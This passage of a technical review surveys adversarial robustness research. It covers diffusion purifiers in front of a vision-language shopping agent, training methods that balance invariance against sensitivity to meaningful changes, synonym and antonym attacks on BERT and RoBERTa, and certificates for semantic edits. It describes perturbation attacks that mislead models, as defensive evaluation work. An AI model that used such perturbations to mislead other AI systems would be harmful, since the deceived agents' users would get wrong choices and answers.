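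Outside small benchmark images, the loss of clean accuracy can be much larger. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language model that chose products on simulated shop pages and answered questions about text in photographs. Many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size that the diffusion model expects. A purifier that did this lowered accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles and taking a vote over 20 purifications reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Each tiled purification of a shop page took about one second with four denoising steps, and 46 seconds with the original 200.

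On the shop pages, the attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The table shows how often the model still chose the right product. The "informed" attacker optimised the perturbation through the defence.

| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
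| Purifier, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Purification worked far better than compression for the same loss of clean accuracy, and a little more noise helped greatly against the informed attacker. But there were only 60 pages, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and a stronger attack could lower the figures in the last column. Lin and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained model, so the results don't show whether adversarial training would have done better on this task.

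### Can a denoiser erase semantic changes?

Any module that removes perturbations makes the whole system invariant to whatever it removes. If it removes information that determines the right answer, no classifier behind it can recover that information. A simple example is the MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white. On digits changed by the ℓ0 attack in Tramèr and colleagues' human study, a defence that filtered the image first agreed with people less than half as often as an undefended network did.

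Diffusion purifiers may be less crude, because they take account of how natural an image looks as well as how far it is from the input. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for an ideal purifier. With σ² = (1 − α)/α as before, the probability of turning the input x into an output x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −‖x̂ − x‖² / 2σ² )

where p(x̂) is the density of natural images at x̂. The first factor favours ordinary pictures and the second favours pictures close to the input.

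Suppose a small detail changes the correct label, and removing it would take a change of ℓ2 length 1. With σ = 0.25, the purifier favors the version without the detail only if that version is about 3,000 times as probable among natural images. With σ = 0.5, a factor of 7.4 is enough. Adding noise to stop more attacks also makes the purifier more likely to replace an unusual but meaningful detail with a familiar one. Large objects are much safer, because undoing a change of length 19, such as the replacement of a goldfinch with a pineapple, would require an astronomically large probability ratio at either noise level.

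Purification may have an advantage over adversarial training, which treats all changes within the perturbation budget alike. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models mainly compress changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserve those that lead from one natural image to another. Purification might therefore preserve a small edit that turns one plausible object into another, whereas an adversarially trained network would learn to ignore the edit if it fell within the budget.

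The losses on text questions are evidence against using a separate purifier, at least for fine detail. Shrinking the image caused most of the loss, but purifying it at full size also hurt performance. When Lin and colleagues purified only the parts of the image that contained text, performance fell about as much as when they purified the whole image, while purifying only the rest caused almost no loss. The purifier was evidently altering the strokes that the model needed to read.

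Accuracy on clean images doesn't show whether a purifier preserves changes in meaning, because a purifier that turned every picture into its most familiar version would still score well on familiar pictures. A direct test would be to purify images that people agree have changed in meaning, such as the altered digits from Tramèr and colleagues' study or a puma with five legs, and ask people to label the results. Nobody appears to have done this for diffusion purifiers.

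## How can a model be designed to be robust without ignoring what matters?

A model can learn to ignore nuisance changes and still respond to semantic ones, but its developers have to specify which changes are which. They can train it on examples of both, or build in facts about the task, such as which rotations don't change the label. The best direct evidence that this works comes from text, where training on synonyms and antonyms together reduced both the errors from reacting to nuisance changes and the errors from missing semantic ones. Researchers have tested most other proposals against only one of these kinds of error.

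### Penalising information that the classifier doesn't use

In the invertible network described earlier, the variables that the classifier didn't use identified MNIST digits slightly better than the logits did. Jacobsen and colleagues explain how this can happen by dividing up the information about the label in two ways:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s) = I(y; n) + I(y; s | n)

The mutual information I(y; x) measures how much knowing the image x reduces uncertainty about its label y. I(y; n | s) is the information that the unused variables n add about the label once the logits s are known. Ordinary cross-entropy training raises I(y; s), but nothing in it lowers I(y; n). The unused variables can therefore also carry information about the label, and an attacker can change what they encode, such as the digit's shape, without changing the logits.

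The independence cross-entropy loss adds a second classifier, D, which tries to predict the label from the unused variables alone:

min over θ, max over D of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ −log p(y | s) + log D(y | n) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. D learns to raise the second term by giving the correct label a high probability, and the network learns to lower it by removing from the unused variables whatever D relies on. In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues add another term that fits a simple probability distribution to the unused variables, which encourages them to be independent of the logits.

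They prove that the logits keep all the available information about the label, even after the data change, under three conditions:

- The unused variables contain no information about the label in the training data.
- The change in the data doesn't add any.
- Knowing the unused variables never makes the logits more informative. This condition fails if, for example, the label is whether two bits match and each group of variables holds one of the bits.

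According to the theorem, the logits keep as much information as the original images contained, but the proof shows only that they keep the information left in the changed images. Keeping information is also a weaker property than accuracy. A classifier that labeled every changed 3 as a 5 and every changed 5 as a 3 would lose no information but would get all those digits wrong.

On MNIST, the new loss barely changed the test error (0.38%, compared with 0.39%). A classifier trained on the unused variables misclassified 27.7% of test digits, up from 0.34%. Guessing would misclassify about 90%, so the unused variables still contained a lot of information about the label and the theorem's first condition didn't hold. Even so, in the examples Jacobsen and colleagues show, changing the unused variables now altered only a digit's style. They did not ask people to label these images, and they did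 not report how often the attack still worked.

They also added misleading clues to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of each training image identified the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. In the other, each digit had its own kind of background texture in the training images but a random one in the test images. The table shows the test error.

| Network and loss | Pixel clue removed | Textures shuffled |
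|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvements of about 38 and 28 points compare the last row with the ResNet, so they include the effect of changing the architecture. On the same network, the loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points.

The method requires an invertible network, in which all the information missing from the logits is in a known place. It also requires a strong second classifier, because the network can otherwise encode information in a form that D can't detect. The experiments did not include small adversarial perturbations, which is an important gap because a network that uses more of the image may also respond to more of its fragile features.

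### Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training

In the artificial task, the feature x₁ determines the label, while x₂ predicts it only because someone curated the data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that randomising x₂ during training would stop a classifier from relying on it. Nobody has a list of such features for real images, so Tramèr and colleagues used transformations known to preserve the label. They rotated and shifted each MNIST digit slightly, added an ℓ∞ perturbation, and trained networks with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4.

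The networks became less robust to the combined attack as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues expected this, because their invariance attack also rotates and shifts digits. With augmentation, more digits of different classes come within the budget of one another, and no network can assign both original labels to an input where their norm balls overlap. Low robust accuracy at a large budget is therefore partly a good sign. However, the results on invariance examples showed that augmentation reduced excessive invariance without removing it.

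The artificial task suggests why augmentation wasn't enough. If x₂ and the faint features are random, only x₁ predicts the label. But an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can set x₁ to zero for both classes, and then no classifier can do better than one that always answers "positive", which is right half the time. Augmentation makes the other features useless for predicting the label, but a budget above 0.5 makes x₁ useless too, so the developer also has to lower the budget.

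### Balancing several nuisance changes

Kamath and colleagues describe the failure of two-stage training on rotations and pixel perturbations as a version of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. This probably happens because nothing in the second stage rewards the first skill. Networks trained on both kinds of change in the second stage kept most of their accuracy on rotated images, which supports this explanation.

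The paper's own method, CuSP, is a curriculum that increases both the rotations and the pixel perturbations each time the learning rate drops. One version starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and pixel changes of up to 2/255, then raises these limits to 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally to 180 degrees and 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at 8/255.

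| Training | Original images | Randomly rotated images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, then pixel perturbations | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Rotations, then both together | 60.3% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| Both together from the start | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Curriculum | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Most of the curriculum's benefit on original and rotated images came from raising the pixel budget gradually. When Kamath and colleagues did only that and used the full range of rotations throughout, accuracy was 62.2% on original images and 61.1% on rotated ones. When they kept the budget at 8/255 and widened only the rotations, accuracy was 58.1% and 55.5%. Even the best version in the table was almost eight points less accurate under PGD than a network trained against pixel perturbations alone.

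Sun and colleagues adjust the balance continuously. Their Pareto adversarial training combines the ordinary loss L₀ with losses under three attacks: pixel perturbations (L₁), local warping (L₂), and transformations of the whole image, such as rotations and shifts (L₃):

α₀L₀ + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃

At each training step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to set the weights. It makes the four weighted losses as equal as possible while keeping the sum of the weights at 1 and the total contribution of the three attack losses at r. The developer sets r, and a larger value puts more emphasis on robustness. Under plain averaging, an attack that is too strong dominates training because it produces a large loss.

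To test this, Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an unusually large pixel budget of 16/255. Each attack score in the table is an average over several attack strengths.

| | Plain average | Pareto, r = 3.5 | Pareto, r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 56.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |
| Pixel perturbations | 64.1% | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| Local warping | 82.5% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Transformations of the whole image | 51.4% | 66.6% | 59.7% |

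The attack scores apparently exclude images that the network misclassified before the attack, since the score of 64.1% is higher than the same network's accuracy on the original images. If so, plain averaging classified about 36% of all images correctly under pixel perturbations, and Pareto training with r = 3.5 classified about 44% correctly. The method's advantage would then be larger than it appears in the table. With a milder training attack, Pareto training had less room to improve on plain averaging and raised the sum of the three attack scores by less than four points.

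Neither Kamath's experiments nor Sun's included semantic changes. Every attack loss they used rewards the network for keeping its prediction, so a network could improve on all these tests while becoming less responsive to changes that matter. To prevent that, the training objective needs a term that rewards the network for responding to those changes.

### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

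Rauter and colleagues added such a term for MNIST by training on altered digits that people had relabelled. In text, a dictionary of antonyms can supply semantic changes without human labelling. Chen and colleagues use one in balanced adversarial training, a response to their finding that the synonym defence SAFER made antonym attacks more successful. For each training sentence x, they make one copy with synonyms and one with an antonym. The simpler version of their loss is

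loss = −log p(y | x) + a · d(x, synonym copy) + b · max(0, m − d(x, antonym copy))

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, and a and b are weights. The second term pulls the synonym copy towards the original. The third pushes the antonym copy away until it is at least a distance m from the original, after which the penalty is zero. Another version, the triplet loss, compares the two distances and requires the antonym copy to be further away than the synonym copy by some margin. Neither version searches for the most damaging replacement, so the method costs less than ordinary adversarial training.

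The table shows results on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Lower attack rates are better.

| Model and training | Accuracy, original sentences | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced (pairs) | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| BERT, balanced (triplets) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
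| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (pairs) | 87.2% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (triplets) | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Balanced training reduced both kinds of error without a meaningful loss of ordinary accuracy, but the improvement was very uneven. Antonym attacks became much less successful, while RoBERTa's resistance to synonym attacks hardly changed. SAFER remained far better against synonym attacks, so a developer who expects only those would still choose it.

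The antonym results may also look better than they are. Training and testing both replaced words with antonyms, so a model could learn to react to antonyms without becoming more sensitive to meaning in general. An antonym attack counts as successful only if the model keeps its old answer, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another appears to have resisted it. This can happen on MNLI, which has three possible answers. And because no person checked the labels, training will have pushed apart some pairs of sentences with the same correct answer. A test with human labels and other kinds of edit, such as changed numbers or names, would show how general the improvement is.

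### Using different targets for large perturbations

Images have no dictionary of antonyms, so a developer needs human labels, or a substitute for them, to identify perturbations that change the label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* uses the network's own predictions as the substitute. Its method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, blends targets for perturbations that may change the label. The paper reports better robustness than TRADES and standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255, as well as improvements on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

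The paper also finds that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given budget can change the oracle's label, and uses this to design better tests for large budgets. This makes sense because a faint object can be erased with a smaller change than a bold one. It suggests that a single budget for a whole dataset is too crude and that low-contrast images need smaller budgets.

Higher robust accuracy at 16/255 doesn't by itself show that the network responds to semantic changes, because some perturbations of that size alter what people see. Testing the method's main claim still requires people to label the perturbed images.

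### Measuring distance after removing known symmetries

Schuchardt and colleagues address part of the misalignment between ordinary norms and the oracle by measuring distance only after undoing the symmetries that a task is known to have. For a group G of transformations, such as all rotations of a molecule, the new distance is

d_G(x, x′) = min over g in G of ‖x − g(x′)‖

If someone rotates a molecule by half a turn and moves one atom slightly, the ordinary distance between the two versions is large, but d_G is no larger than the atom's movement. A model is robust in this sense if its prediction stays the same for every x′ with d_G(x, x′) ≤ ε. Some outputs should change with the input, such as the predicted forces on a molecule's atoms, which should rotate when the molecule does. The definition then requires the output to rotate with the molecule and limits only the remaining difference.

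This kind of robustness can be easy to guarantee. Suppose that a model is exactly invariant to G and has an ordinary certificate of radius ε at x. If d_G(x, x′) ≤ ε, some transformation g brings x′ into the norm ball around x, so the model gives g(x′) the same label as x. Because the model is invariant, it gives x′ that label too. The certificate therefore covers every rotated copy of the ball without extra computation. Schuchardt and Günnemann had already used known invariances to extend certificates in 2022.

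The definition also allows no new semantic changes if the symmetries are correct. When the oracle gives x′ and g(x′) the same label, the smallest change that alters the label is as large under d_G as under the ordinary norm. A budget that was safe under the ordinary norm is therefore still safe under d_G, and it covers many more nuisance changes. This is an advantage over raising ε, which adds both nuisance and semantic changes.

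However, the method can't correct a budget that was too large. A change of 20 pixels still turns a 3 into a 5, no matter how the evaluator treats shifts. The method also works only for changes that someone can describe as a symmetry, which excludes most differences in lighting, background or style. Using a wrong symmetry is harmful. For example, if G contains half-turns, the distance between a 6 and a 9 can be almost zero. The guarantee holds only if the model is both invariant and robust, but built-in invariance can shrink the margin, as it did with the white and black dots.

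### Certificates for changes described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness to changes such as "more triangular" or "on a plate", which no pixel norm or symmetry describes. The method applies to models like CLIP, which convert images and captions into vectors of length 1 in the same space. To classify an image, the model compares the image's vector with the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a gyoza" and chooses the closest.

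To describe a change of shape, the user supplies two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part inside the plane and a part at right angles to it, then turns the first part through an angle φ towards "triangular" and leaves the second alone. The difference between the scores of any two classes along this path is

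A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the image and the captions. Solving for the angles at which this is zero gives every point where the prediction could change. Unlike a norm-ball certificate, the result covers both stability and response, because it lists each interval along the path with the class that the model predicts there.

In one example, the model labels a picture "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and "samosa" after that. The prediction never changes on the way to "on a plate". It changes to "dumplings" after 63% of the way to "soft", a change of photographic style. Whether these changes are errors depends on the oracle, which the certificate doesn't include. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, but the most similar pictures at the end of the first path are samosas. A gyoza is a kind of dumpling, so the change on the "soft" path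 isn't clearly wrong either.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the paths match visible changes by using sequences of images in which one property gradually changes. For each sequence, they measured the share of the path on which the prediction stays the same and compared it with the share for a path fitted to the real image vectors. They also tested ExactLine, an older method that blends two images pixel by pixel. With generated pictures of pets whose texture changes, the two shares differed by an average of 18.1 percentage points for ExactLine. For the new paths, the difference was 7.4 points when captions defined the change and 6.7 when an example image set its end point.

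Results on real photographs varied more. For changes of colour in pictures of cars, the discrepancy fell from 32.8 points with ExactLine to 11.3 with captions. For changes of viewpoint in pictures of aircraft, it was still 26.8 points with captions. For changes of aircraft backgrounds, captions did slightly worse than ExactLine (14.9 against 13.0). The vision-language model put the real photographs in order, so the test partly compares the model with itself. Some perfect scores also mean little, because the prediction never changed along the reference path.

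The certificate is exact for the path through the model's vector space, but real images may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues therefore also certify every vector within a distance δ of it. This guarantee holds at points on the path where the winning class leads each rival by more than δ times the distance between the two classes' caption vectors. They did not estimate how large δ must be for real images, and the certified share of the path shrinks as δ grows. An attacker who changes pixels can also move the image's vector in directions that no caption describes. The method is therefore more useful for finding out what a model responds to than for protecting it from attack.

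### Separating meaning from wording inside language models

If a language model represented meaning and wording in separate directions, a developer could make it ignore changes in wording but still respond to changes in meaning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) looked for such directions in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using 1,400 prompts, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 versions that change the meaning. For example, "What is the official language of France?" might be paraphrased as "Which language holds official status in France?", while a version with a different meaning might be "What is the national currency of France?"

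For each prompt, they recorded how the hidden state (the model's internal vector at the last word) moved under each kind of edit. They then looked for directions v with a large value of

λ(v) = average squared movement along v when the meaning changes / average squared movement along v under paraphrase

They added a small constant to the denominator because a few paraphrases can't cover thousands of dimensions. They used half the edits to find the directions and kept the rest for testing.

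Dasgupta and colleagues then replaced the part of a prompt's hidden state along these directions with the corresponding part from another prompt, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-word predictions shifted. The predictions shifted by 0.034 to 0.052, depending on the model, when the other prompt was a paraphrase, and by 0.337 to 0.427 when it was a version with a different meaning. Some of this difference arises because they chose directions along which paraphrases move the hidden state very little, so swapping in a paraphrase's values makes only a small change.

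The separation was also one-sided, because replacing the rest of the hidden state, which should hold only wording, shifted the predictions by similar amounts for paraphrases and for changes of meaning. The remaining directions therefore still contain some meaning, and a defence that deleted them could make a model ignore changes of meaning. Each prompt also had its own set of directions, so these results don't provide one filter for all inputs.

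In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) tried to find one shared set of directions, training 256 for each of seven models. Their loss rewards the directions for reconstructing changes of meaning, using at most 32 at a time, and penalises them for responding to paraphrases. They then divided the squared response to changes of meaning by the squared response to paraphrases, so a ratio above 1 means the directions respond more to changes of meaning.

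For random directions, the ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86, so paraphrases typically moved the hidden state further than changes of meaning did. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same misalignment for pixels, and requiring only stability within some distance of a hidden state would run into the same problem. The trained directions had ratios between 1.05 and 2.05, or up to 2.19 when the model could adjust their strengths for each prompt. Directions trained only to reconstruct changes of meaning had ratios between 0.58 and 1.02, so the penalty on paraphrases was necessary for the higher ratios.

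The directions also affected what the models predicted. Ahtesham and Zhong took prompts with a changed meaning and removed the 32 strongest components of that change. This closed a median of 7% to 29% of the gap between the model's predictions and those for the original prompt, while removing unrelated components of the same size had almost no effect. On topics absent from training, the shared directions had ratios from 0.96, for DeepSeek's model, to 1.76. On unfamiliar styles of paraphrase, every model's ratio stayed above 1.

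These ratios are modest for a defence. Even at a ratio of 2, a paraphrase produces on average half as much squared response as a change of meaning, and an attacker would search for a paraphrase that produces much more. Neither study tested such an attack or used the directions to make a model more robust. Both define meaning independently of any task. Changing a sentence from formal to casual counts as a paraphrase in their data, but it would be a change of meaning for a model that has to judge formality.

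### Reporting both kinds of error

Many of these proposals are hard to compare because they are tested either on changes that should affect the output or on changes that shouldn't, but not both. In Chen and colleagues' results, SAFER is the best defence for BERT on MNLI when attackers can use only synonyms. But an attacker who can use either synonyms or antonyms would choose antonyms against SAFER and succeed 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% against ordinary training with no defence and 34.3% against balanced training with triplets.

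A fair evaluation could follow five steps:

1. State the task and the oracle, because they determine which changes are semantic.
2. Choose the perturbation budget and have people label altered inputs at that budget, mixed with unaltered ones to check that the labellers are reliable. Report how often the label changed and how often people couldn't agree on one.
3. Attack the model with changes that should leave the label alone, using an adaptive attack, and score its predictions against the human labels.
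4. Attack it again with changes that people agree alter the label. Count a prediction as correct only if it matches the new label, since merely abandoning the old one isn't enough. Include some kinds of change that were absent from training.
5. Report both error rates next to accuracy on unaltered inputs, for the defended model and for an undefended one with the same architecture.

Human labels on perturbed inputs matter most when the perturbation budget is large, as in the MNIST tests at 0.4. When the budget is small, labeling a modest sample may be enough to confirm that almost no labels change.

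The semantic test needs more images than most studies have used. Measuring an error rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 successful semantic changes, and measuring it to within 5 points takes almost 400. At the 21% success rate of Tramèr's automated attack with a budget of 0.3, collecting 100 successes would take nearly 500 attempts. Editing by hand can succeed more often, but it takes time for every image. Researchers can publish the altered inputs with their human labels, as Tramèr and colleagues did, so that others can test new models on the same set without repeating this work. Each model still needs new attacks, because a defence may learn to handle the published examples and still fail on others.
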